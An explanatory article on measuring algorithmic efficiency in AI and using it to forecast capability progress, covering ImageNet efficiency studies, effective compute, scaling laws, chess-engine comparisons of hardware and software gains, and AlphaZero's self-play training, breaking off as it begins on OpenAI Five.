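# Using algorithmic efficiency trends to forecast AI capability progress

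## What an efficiency gain is and how it enters a forecast

In artificial intelligence, algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance. Better algorithms cause part of the fall, and better data and training methods cause the rest, so the name is a little too narrow, and some researchers prefer "software progress". Developers build more capable systems partly by using more computation and partly by using it more efficiently, and a forecast that counts only chips and electricity leaves out the efficiency gains.

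A forecast that leaves out efficiency gains can miss a large part of AI progress. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that outsiders overestimate the computation behind its Claude models and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms.

Some of the fastest measured efficiency gains come from games. The rules of Go determine who won, so a program can score every attempt correctly with little computation. Nobody has a comparable way to score a legal strategy or a research plan, and we don't yet know whether rates measured in games help predict progress on such work.

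### Training, in outline

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes them a little at a time so that the network does better on examples, and each change requires additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Developers often don't publish the number of operations used in training, so outsiders estimate it. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* multiplies two cards by a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second each, 5.5 days, and an assumed utilization of 33% to get about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 33% is a guess based on experience. McCandlish's ceiling for most of the 2026 Claude models, 10²⁶ FLOP, is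 200 million times AlexNet's total.

When researchers train the same kind of network at increasing scale, its performance tends to improve smoothly. A scaling law is a curve fitted to such runs that relates performance to compute, model size or data. For language models, a power law often fits well over a wide range: *L*(*C*) = *aC*^(−*b*), where *C* is training compute, *L* is the model's error, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the error by the same percentage.

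The error here is the loss in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. If the model assigned probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log *p*, and the reported figure is the average over many tokens. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the loss of OpenAI's models on its internal code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 by late 2026.

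Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining to make it useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score called the reward signal, and has its parameters adjusted so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A reward is verifiable when a program can compute it by checking the result, such as whether an answer matches the correct one or code passes its tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that gains in general-purpose systems increasingly come from post-training.

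Game-playing systems can learn by reinforcement alone. In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does, and no human has to supply example games or grade the moves. AlphaZero, a 2018 program from DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go this way.

### Holding performance fixed

Researchers mostly report progress as a higher score, but scores are a poor measure of progress. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out that raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than raising it from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. They instead hold performance fixed and measure the computation needed to reach it, an approach taken from classical computer science, where people judge a sorting algorithm by how much computation it needs to sort a list.

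Suppose an older method needs *C*_old(*p*) operations to reach performance *p*, and a newer one needs *C*_new(*p*). The compute efficiency gain is

*g* = *C*_old(*p*) / *C*_new(*p*).

An efficiency gain can be shown on a graph of performance against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. In a 2026 guide to the subject, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that the new method shifts the whole curve left by the factor *g*. The horizontal gap between the old and new curves at a given performance shows the compute saved, and the vertical gap at a given budget shows the improvement in performance. A developer who spends *C* with the new method gets the performance the old method would have reached with *g* × *C*. With a gain of 3, a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old method.

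A single number can describe the shift only if the two curves are parallel. If the new curve is steeper, the saving grows with the budget (a scale-dependent improvement), and a gain measured at one scale holds only near that scale.

Under this definition, the saving can come from any part of training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes methods for "reasoning models", developed around September 2024, that made extra post-training compute worthwhile. It estimates that about $2 million of such post-training let a developer match the performance of a $200 million pretraining run with a $20 million one. The roughly tenfold saving comes entirely from the smaller pretraining run, even though the new methods apply to post-training.

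### Other things that get cheaper

Data efficiency is a separate quantity that measures how little experience or text a system needs to reach a given performance. In reinforcement learning, it is usually called sample efficiency. A method may need less data but more compute, because it learns more from a small dataset by doing much more computation on each example. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, Hernandez and Brown's summary of their study, treats sample efficiency as the measure that matters when data is scarce, and adds that data is scarce for many tasks of interest.

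Cheaper hardware lowers the price of each operation but doesn't change the number of operations needed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the relation between spending and performance as two nested functions. Hardware price-performance turns dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency turns operations into performance. (The paper uses "compute efficiency" for the two combined, a wider sense than the one here.) According to the figures it cites, the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, while the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

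They also cite the dollar cost of training to that accuracy, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. That cost mixes algorithmic and hardware progress with other causes. Hernandez and Brown report that in DawnBench, a public contest at nearly the same accuracy, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 less than a year after the contest was announced, which is faster than either chips or algorithms improve. They list falling cloud prices and better use of each chip's capacity among the causes. So although four years of nine-month halvings (a factor of 40) and four years of hardware progress (a factor of 4) multiply to 160, close to the observed 200, the agreement looks like luck.

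Efficiency gains also reduce the cost of inference, which is the use of a finished model. A developer pays for training once but for inference at every query, so inference makes up most of the cost of a successful product. Inference efficiency has improved at a similar pace to training efficiency. Hernandez and Brown found that ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy with an 18-fold gain in inference efficiency after five years, a doubling every 15 months. This gain changes what a system costs to run, but they were more interested in what could be built.

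The distinction between building a model and running it has become less clear since 2020, because current models can use more compute on harder questions. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on this compute changes an agent's measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. Holding such a model's performance fixed therefore also requires holding its compute per answer fixed.

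### AlexNet's accuracy for a forty-fourth of the compute

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, used AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet as their fixed level. They measured it as 79.1% "top-5" accuracy, meaning the correct label is among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. They then trained a series of later networks, mostly from public re-implementations, and noted when each one reached that accuracy. They calculated the compute for each by multiplying the operations per image, the number of images in one pass over the training set (1.28 million), and the number of passes needed to reach the target.

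AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, published in 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The ratio is 44.

An efficiency gain of about 45 times is 5.5 doublings. If the gain was spread evenly over seven years, efficiency doubled about every 15 months; the reported figure is 16. Moore's law, the historical trend of hardware improving twofold every two years, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

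The split of the gain for each network that held the efficiency record at some point is more uneven than the smooth headline rate suggests:

| Network | Gain from fewer passes over the data | Gain from fewer operations per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
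| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more compute per pass over the training data than AlexNet, but less in total because it needed only an eleventh as many passes. The ShuffleNets got most of their advantage from using less compute per pass. EfficientNet-b0 used more compute per pass than the ShuffleNets but needed very few passes. Hernandez and Brown call the saving in passes "data efficiency". The term is fair in that the later networks needed to see each picture fewer times, but misleading in that every network trained on the same 1.28 million pictures, and the experiment didn't test whether fewer pictures would have been enough.

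Hernandez and Brown attribute the gain to a handful of design changes, including batch normalization (rescaling the signals inside the network during training), residual connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer), sparser wiring, automated search over architectures, and choosing the right size of network for the job. They acknowledge that they didn't run controlled experiments to isolate each change's share. Most of these ideas aren't specific to photographs, so there is some reason to expect similar gains elsewhere.

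The factor of 44 is a good measurement of something narrow, and it depends on how the comparison is set up. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the same calculation would give 30. The learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large each adjustment is as training goes on) also matters. Under the standard schedule, many of the newer networks hit the target at exactly pass 31, when the learning rate dropped. Smoothing the schedule often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. Other choices lower the estimate, since nobody had tuned the newer networks to reach a mediocre accuracy quickly. The count also covers only the final training run, so it leaves out the compute used to search for EfficientNet's architecture. The rate of improvement held up at one other accuracy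 level, that of the 2015 network ResNet-50, where the doubling time was 17 months.

### Catching up and moving ahead

All of this is catch-up progress, the falling cost of reaching a level that some system has already reached. Frontier progress is the rise in the best performance anyone can reach. Pilz and colleagues call the corresponding effects the access effect and the performance effect. In their model, the same shift of the curve lets newcomers reach the old level for less and the biggest spender reach a higher one. Forecasters therefore often use catch-up rates, which are comparatively easy to measure, to predict frontier progress.

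Training costs and frontier performance need not change at the same rate. Pilz and colleagues give the example of handwritten digit recognition, where classifiers have been above 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Training one can keep getting cheaper without any meaningful improvement in the best accuracy.

A larger gap causes the ImageNet study to understate progress. It measures gains only from AlexNet onward, so it leaves out the work that made AlexNet possible. Hernandez and Brown suggest imagining that someone had scaled up DQN, an earlier system for learning video games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that preceded AlphaZero. They think this could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo did, or more. Nobody will ever run that experiment, so the saving never enters a trend line. They conclude that new capabilities probably account for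 more of total progress than the gains they could observe.

Catch-up rates also depend on which model first reached a given capability level. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* objected that its result depended on a few models, among them Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for poor efficiency. The next developer to match an inefficient model will do so with much less compute, so the measured saving will be large even if the best available methods have hardly changed.

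### Effective compute

Forecasters put the two sources of improvement on one scale by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the compute efficiency gain since a reference date. OpenAI's summary compares this to adjusting money for inflation. An operation in 2019 achieved more than one in 2012, so a raw count of operations understates the growth in effective compute.

Hernandez and Brown worked through the first example. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Efficiency at AlexNet's level of performance improved 25-fold by 2018 (this is the figure for ShuffleNet v2, since EfficientNet came a year later). Multiplying the two gives 7.5 million, which means that someone using only 2012 methods would have needed 7.5 million times the compute of the largest 2012 run to match the largest runs of 2018.

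In doublings, that is about 18 from compute and under 5 from efficiency. Better chips explain little of the 18, since Moore's law gives only 3 doublings in six years. Nearly all the rest came from higher spending and from getting better at running many chips on one problem at once.

Multiplying the 25-fold efficiency gain by the 300,000-fold growth in compute assumes that better methods helped the largest training runs as much as they helped small image classifiers. The 25 comes from small classifiers at a level of accuracy that was old by 2018. The 300,000 comes from the largest runs in the field, which by 2020 included AlphaZero, OpenAI's Dota 2 player and language systems. Hernandez and Brown call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, and think 25 is probably too low. They found a 61-fold gain in three years in machine translation, and even faster gains over shorter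 periods in Go and Dota 2.

### From a rate to a forecast

The recipe for a forecast has three steps.

1. Measure the rate at which efficiency improves, as a doubling time *d*.
2. Extend it. After *t* years the efficiency gain is 2^(*t*/*d*), and multiplying it by the expected growth in training compute gives effective compute.
3. Convert effective compute into capability, usually with a scaling law or some other fitted relation between past compute and past results.

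Pilz and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled every six months since 2010, a factor of 256 over four years. With the 16-month doubling time for efficiency, efficiency contributes another factor of 8, and effective compute rises about 2,000-fold. With the nine-month doubling time, efficiency contributes a factor of 40, and effective compute rises about 10,000-fold.

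Both of those doubling times describe image classification on ImageNet. At nearly the same accuracy, about 93%, Hernandez and Brown estimate a doubling time of 17 months, and the later analysis estimates nine. The measured rate can therefore be off by almost a factor of two even on the best-studied benchmark. Estimates for language models vary much more, and Ho found published figures ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

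Extending the rate assumes that future progress will resemble past progress. Hernandez and Brown declined to predict whether it would, because they considered a credible forecast a substantial project in itself. Recent evidence weighs against assuming a constant pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested each curve on data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. A straight line fitted to the earlier years would have underestimated later progress.

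Converting performance into capability is difficult for a different reason. Pilz and colleagues define performance as a hard metric such as loss, and capability as the problems a system can solve in the world. Scaling laws predict performance. Pachocki, who wants the industry to track loss, concedes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows.

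IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* includes figures from Kaplan's article that show the size of that blind spot. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical pretraining losses, 0.904 and 0.902, yet they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of a composite capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss of 0.876 (lower is better) but scores 137. A forecaster who predicted capability from loss alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

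## Chess and Go programs: better software or faster machines

In chess, winning games is both what researchers measure and what developers want, so chess avoids the problem that pretraining loss poses for language models. Chess programs date back to the 1950s, and some of the old ones still run on modern computers. Researchers can therefore play old programs against new ones on equal hardware to see how much of the progress came from better software and how much from faster machines.

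A conventional chess program, or engine, tries out its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on, and scores the positions it reaches. Each position it examines is called a node. A faster machine examines more nodes in the same time, while a better program selects more useful nodes to examine or scores them more accurately. Programmers wrote the older engines by hand instead of training them, so "compute" in this section mostly means the computation an engine uses to choose a move.

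### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength in Elo points, a scale named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score between the players, where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. If player A has rating *R*_A and player B has rating *R*_B, A's expected score per game is

*E*_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

For a player who is 200 rating points ahead, the exponent is −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32. The expected score is 1/(1 + 0.32), or about 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. The expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A rating strictly holds only within the pool of players that produced it, so two rating lists can give the same engine different numbers.

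### Grace's estimate: about half each

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that the best chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that Go programs had gained about one stone a year over three decades. (Go handicaps are measured in stones, the extra pieces the weaker player starts with on the board.) She attributed roughly half of the progress in each game to hardware.

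She often didn't know which computers the programs had used, so she assumed they ran on good machines of their time, estimated how many rating points faster hardware had added, and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. The hard part was estimating how many points each doubling in speed added. In the 1970s Ken Thompson had played versions of his chess engine Belle against each other and found that searching one level deeper added about 200 points, though less once the engine was rated above 2,000. Each extra level required about six times the speed, which works out to 77 points per doubling. Users of chess forums put the figure at 60.

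Other evidence suggested a smaller gain from faster hardware. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which publishes a long-running rating list, moved to machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Ratings rose by 120 points on average. After deducting typical gains for the cores and the operating system, Grace attributed between 0 and 30 points to the doubled speed. If chips double in speed every two years, hardware would explain 30 of the 50 points gained each year at 60 points per doubling, and 15 at 30 points per doubling. She calls the estimates very noisy, and they allow little more precision than saying that hardware explains roughly half of the progress.

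For Go, she used experiments in which programs ran more or fewer simulated games before each move. Doubling the number of games added about 100 Elo points, so a program in the middle of the range would beat a copy of itself with half the compute about 65% of the time. The gain shrank with each further doubling. Progress in Go was also uneven. In a yearly challenge against strong young human players, the record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but at another point it stayed the same for three years.

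Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attribute a much larger share of chess progress to hardware. They fitted a line to the ratings and computing power of 31 chess programs and found that ten times the compute goes with 242 more Elo points. Differences in compute explain 88% of the variation in ratings in chess and 49% in Go.

The 88% figure is hard to interpret as hardware's share, because newer programs usually have both faster computers and better software. Fitting a line to ratings and compute therefore attributes some of the gains from software to hardware. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the contribution of computing power implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it.

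### Christiano's two matches

Some software improvements help only on fast machines, so they can't be credited entirely to software or to hardware. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He wanted to isolate the effect of better software alone because it bears on how fast AI would improve if software research grew enormously.

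He proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one, both among the best of their time:

- Run the old engine on a computer of its own era, and find how little compute the new engine needs to beat it.
- Run the new engine on a current computer, and find how much compute the old engine needs to beat it.

Both matches measure the compute efficiency gain, but at different levels of play. The match on the old computer shows how much software has improved at the task the old engine was built for. The match on the current computer also includes what the new engine gained by adapting to faster machines. Suppose the new engine could win with 1% of the old computer's power, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the current computer's power to win. Software would then have improved 100-fold on the old task, and adaptation to faster machines would account for another factor of 100.

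Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment. He wanted to exclude opening books and endgame tables (moves worked out in advance) if producing them had taken more compute than the old engine's developers had available. Including them could make human research look more productive than it was.

### hippke's experiments

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke slowed down Stockfish 8, a leading chess engine from 2016, until it played at an Elo rating of 2,850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat him in 1997. hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 could have reached this level on an ordinary PC from 1994, and that modern software provided the same gain as two to three orders of magnitude more compute.

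The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (hippke, 2021), replaced a rough conversion between processor speeds with measured nodes per second. With these measurements, the earliest PC that could match Kasparov using a modern engine dates from 1997 instead of 1994. Engines running on PCs of their own time reached that level only around 2006, so better software still accounted for a difference of about ten years.

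The same post measured how much compute is worth to one fixed engine. Stockfish 8 began with 17.5 million nodes per move and played a copy of itself that had half as many. That copy then played one with half as many again, and so on down to about 4,300. Grouping the twelve halvings in fours gives three 16-fold cuts:

| Cut in nodes per move | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 97 |
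| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 403 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 899 |

The individual steps are noisy. The engine lost 14 points at the first halving, a difference too small for a 100-game match to measure reliably. But the overall pattern is far larger than the noise. Doubling an engine's time adds hundreds of points when it has very little time, but very few when it already has plenty.

At Christiano's request, hippke tested Stockfish 3, released in 2013, against Stockfish 13, released in 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer engine. hippke then held Stockfish 3 at 10 million nodes per move and reduced Stockfish 13's nodes until the two were evenly matched, at 0.375 million. That is a factor of about 27, which hippke rounds to 30, based on only ten games. Since the two ratios nearly agree, adaptation to bigger computers seems to have mattered little over those eight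 years.

The other opponent was Rebel 6, a top engine of the mid-1990s. It needed 16 million nodes per move to match Stockfish 13 at 20,000, so the newer engine needed about 800 times less compute. When hippke let both engines use about 17.5 million nodes per move, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest. Its score of 0.47% corresponds to a gap of about 930 Elo points, and hippke reports 941, give or take 63.

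Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3,630 at this setting, which puts Rebel at 2,689 on modern hardware. Rebel's rating on a 1994 Pentium was 2,415, so about 200 times more compute raised it by only 274 points.

| | Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13 | Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | about 8 years | about 25 years |
| Growth in hardware speed | 8-fold | about 200-fold |
| Points the old engine gains from it | 189 | 274 |
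| Points gained per doubling | 63 | 36 |
| Gap at equal compute | 379 | 941 |
| Compute saved by the new engine | about 30-fold | about 800-fold |

Rebel's result also shows how much the line fitted by Thompson and colleagues overstates the contribution of hardware. They found a gain of 242 points for ten times the compute, while Rebel gained about 120 from the same increase with its software held fixed.

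### Why the software share changes with the period

From Rebel on its 1994 computer to Stockfish 13 on a 2020 one is a rise of 1,215 points, or just under 50 a year, in line with Grace's figure. Faster hardware supplied 274 of them, about 23%, and software supplied the other 77%. Over the shorter period hippke found a more even split. An eightfold faster chip closed 189 of the 379 points between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 on a public rating list, which leaves half for software. (The Stockfish team's own tests put the gap at 631, because playing versions of one engine against each other exaggerates differences. On that figure software gets 70%.)

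hippke puts the software share at about 50% over ten years and nearly 80% over 25, and attributes the rise to diminishing returns from speed. An eightfold speedup is three doublings, each worth 63 Elo points to Stockfish 3. A 200-fold speedup is between seven and eight doublings, each worth only 36 points on average to Rebel. Over a longer period, the old engine gets more doublings, and the later ones hardly help it. Hardware's share of the Elo gain can therefore keep shrinking even if chips and software both improve as fast as before.

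Some of the rise, though, comes from how the points are counted. The public list rates engines at equivalent speed, so its 379 points already measure software alone. The 189 points from hardware should be added to them, just as Rebel's 274 are added to the 941. On that basis, software's share over the eight years is up to two thirds. It may be somewhat lower, since gaps between engines narrow when both have more time to search.

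The rise disappears when progress is counted in doublings of compute. Over eight years, chips contributed three doublings and software five (a factor of 32), so software's share was 63%. Over 25 years, chips contributed 7.6 doublings and software 9.6 (a factor of 800), so software's share was 56%. This measure is more useful for forecasting because effective compute is also a product of hardware and software factors. It also brings hippke's results close to Grace's figure of roughly half.

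The 800-fold compute saving holds only at the strength Rebel reaches on a modern computer. Christiano's other match would give Rebel enough compute to equal Stockfish 13 at full speed. If each doubling of compute adds 36 rating points, Rebel would need 26 doublings, or roughly 70 million times the compute, to close the 941-point gap, and diminishing returns would push that figure higher. By this extrapolation, the saving between the two programs could be 800-fold at one level of play and many millions-fold at another.

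### What this does to a yearly rate

Any single rate of efficiency growth for chess assumes a level of play, often implicitly. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year between 2013 and 2024. It converts a rating gain of Δ*E* points into a compute saving of exp(Δ*E*/143), so every 99 points counts as one doubling. For Stockfish 8, however, doubling compute added anywhere from 14 to 335 points, depending on the level of play. Between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, the formula gives a saving of about 80-fold using the Stockfish team's own ratings and 14-fold using the public list, whereas hippke measured 32-fold directly.

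The rating gain from newer software also depends on thinking time. In the Computer Chess Index (2026) ratings, Stockfish gained 395 points between version 11 in January 2020 and version 18 in January 2026 at the shortest of three time limits, but only 225 at the longest.

Stating the gain as a compute saving avoids converting from Elo, but the rates still differ. The 32-fold saving over eight years means a doubling every 19 months, while Rebel's 800-fold saving over 25 years means one every 31 months. Stockfish's developers say that version 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. The two releases were 38 months apart, so efficiency doubled at least every 15 months. Language models show a similar dependence on scale.

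All of these ratios exclude the computation used for training. Since version 12, released in September 2020, Stockfish has scored positions with a small neural network, and that release added 168 points at the shortest time limit in the Computer Chess Index. For version 19, released in 2026, the developers used hundreds of billions of training positions. Some of Stockfish 13's advantage over Rebel thus comes from computation that nobody could have afforded in the 1990s and that isn't included in a count of nodes per move. Christiano had intended to use a version from before the network for this kind of reason. The problem is worse for engines trained by self-play, which use most of their computation in training.

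### Whether chess is a fair example

A commenter on Christiano's post objected that chess is far from a typical problem. People can study decades of steady progress in chess only because progress was slow and no single breakthrough completed it. On some other problems, the commenter wrote, one paper cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude, and on others nearly all the progress came from hardware. If Christiano had picked chess because it was easy to measure, his result would be no evidence of where transformative AI falls in that range.

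Chess programs have improved smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in the ratings and found none equal to ten years of normal progress. The largest, in 2008, equaled four years, and new test hardware caused part of it. Stockfish's switch to a neural network was a bigger step than the small tricks the commenter had in mind, but it still equaled months or a few years of progress.

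Christiano agreed that board games have an obvious simple thing to try, and that progress on them therefore started early. But he knew of very few giant breakthroughs on problems that people already cared about, and he thought machine learning was also a slow accumulation of little tricks. In his view, chess differs from image recognition mainly in having cleaner data, because researchers kept one measure of performance for chess but moved on to harder tasks in image recognition.

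His argument doesn't depend on chess being typical. He wanted to know how much extra research improves performance in several fields. If doubling the research effort doubled performance in a few of them, he would take that as evidence that neural networks behave similarly. If such returns were rare, he would doubt that they could last in neural networks, even after seeing them there for a while.

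Erdil and colleagues later estimated this quantity. Their model is

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^(−*β*)*I*^*λ*,

where *A* is efficiency, *I* is research effort, and *θ*, *β* and *λ* are constants. A positive *β* means that improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises, and *λ* describes how much extra effort speeds things up. The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* gives the long-run return. When *r* is 1, efficiency eventually grows as fast as research effort does.

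| Field | Doubling time of efficiency | Estimated *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | varies, as above | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 6.3 years | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 |
| Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 3.5 |

Among the last four fields, the doubling times differ by a factor of eight and the returns by a factor of about three. That supports Christiano, since returns to research seem to carry over between fields better than the rate of progress does. The support is weak because each of those four estimates of returns rests on a single long-run average, and the 90% range for reinforcement learning runs from 0.5 to 3.7. The statistical method also used a prior with a median of 1, which pulls the estimates together. Even for Stockfish, where the data are much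 better, the only measure of research effort is the number of tests its developers ran each day.

The comparison doesn't address the wider form of the selection objection, because every field in the table has a clear score. Grace warned that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, particularly when developers use the measurements to guide their work. Stockfish's developers constantly use measurements this way, testing changes in large numbers of very fast games, some lasting about 30 seconds.

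## Self-play: how fast the cost of a strong player fell

For programs that learn by self-play, the quantity to track is training compute. Around 2019, researchers began to estimate how fast the compute needed to train a strong player was falling. Their estimates include an 8-fold reduction in a year in Go, a 5-fold reduction in two months in the video game Dota 2, and a 50-fold reduction by the Go program KataGo relative to a comparable system.

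### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned from no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training loop that AlphaZero later took over with small changes:

1. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability *p* for each possible move and a value *v*, the expected result of the game. At the start, the network's parameters are random and both outputs are worthless.
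2. Before each move, a tree search looks ahead by following one line of play at a time (a playout). At each step it picks the move with the highest average value so far plus a bonus proportional to *p*/(1 + *N*), where *N* is the number of times it has already tried that move. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the line. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 playouts per move. The share of playouts that went to each move, *π*, is usually a better guide to good play than *p*.
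3. The program plays both sides of a whole game, choosing moves according to *π*. At the end, the rules determine the result *z*: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in AlphaZero, 0 for a draw.
4. Training adjusts the parameters *θ* to reduce the error *l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖².

The first term of the error shrinks as the predicted value approaches the actual result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters from growing too large. A better network makes the next search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

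This loop never runs out of training data, because every game produces more. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. Playing the games takes computation, however. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to play AlphaZero's games, and only 64 newer ones to adjust the network.

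An opponent of equal strength matters because small improvements then change who wins. A beginner who played only champions would lose every game, and the results would hardly distinguish good moves from bad ones.

The rules give an exact score with little computation. They also determine which position follows each move, so the search can look ahead without a human judge or a physical experiment. But an exact score can still carry little information. A game of some 150 moves produces only one win or loss, which doesn't show which moves mattered. The search partly makes up for this by providing a target for the move probabilities at every turn.

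AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish in chess after four hours of training, the champion program Elmo in shogi after less than two hours, and, after eight hours, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that one method could be both general and strong. This generality meant giving up an advantage in Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change the game, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each position into eight training examples. Chess has no such symmetry, so AlphaZero didn't use this method in any of the three games.

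### From AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero: eightfold, or much less

Hernandez and Brown, whose ImageNet study also includes a few estimates for games, calculated that AlphaZero needed 8 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero to reach the same strength about a year later. They started from OpenAI's earlier estimates of training compute, which imply that AlphaZero's full run used 4.4 times less than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero drew level with AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so they multiplied:

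4.4 × 700,000/390,000 ≈ 8.

The trouble is that DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. One run lasted 3 days and the other 40 days, with a network twice as deep. A rough measure of training effort is the number of positions used to adjust the network, multiplied by the network's depth in blocks:

| Run | Training positions | Blocks | Effort relative to AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 1.4 billion | 20 | 0.5 |
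| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 6.3 billion | 40 | 4.4 |
| AlphaZero | 2.9 billion | 20 | 1 |

The 4.4 figure therefore seems to describe the 40-day run. But the AlphaZero preprint compares AlphaZero's strength in Go only with the 3-day version, which AlphaZero beat by 60 games to 40, and says DeepMind did not try to reproduce the longer run. If the 390,000 steps also refer to the 3-day version, the estimate combines the training effort of one player with the strength of a weaker one. Compared with the 3-day run alone, AlphaZero would have needed about 10% more effort by this measure, rather than 8 times less.

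The measure is crude because it leaves out the self-play games, which took most of the computation, but it is enough to make the 8-fold figure doubtful. AlphaZero's designers were also trying to make the method work for several games, not to reduce the computation needed to train it in Go.

### OpenAI Five and its Rerun

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map, mostly without seeing what the other team is doing. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions in April 2019. It made about 20,000 decisions per character in a game, which lasts about 45 minutes.

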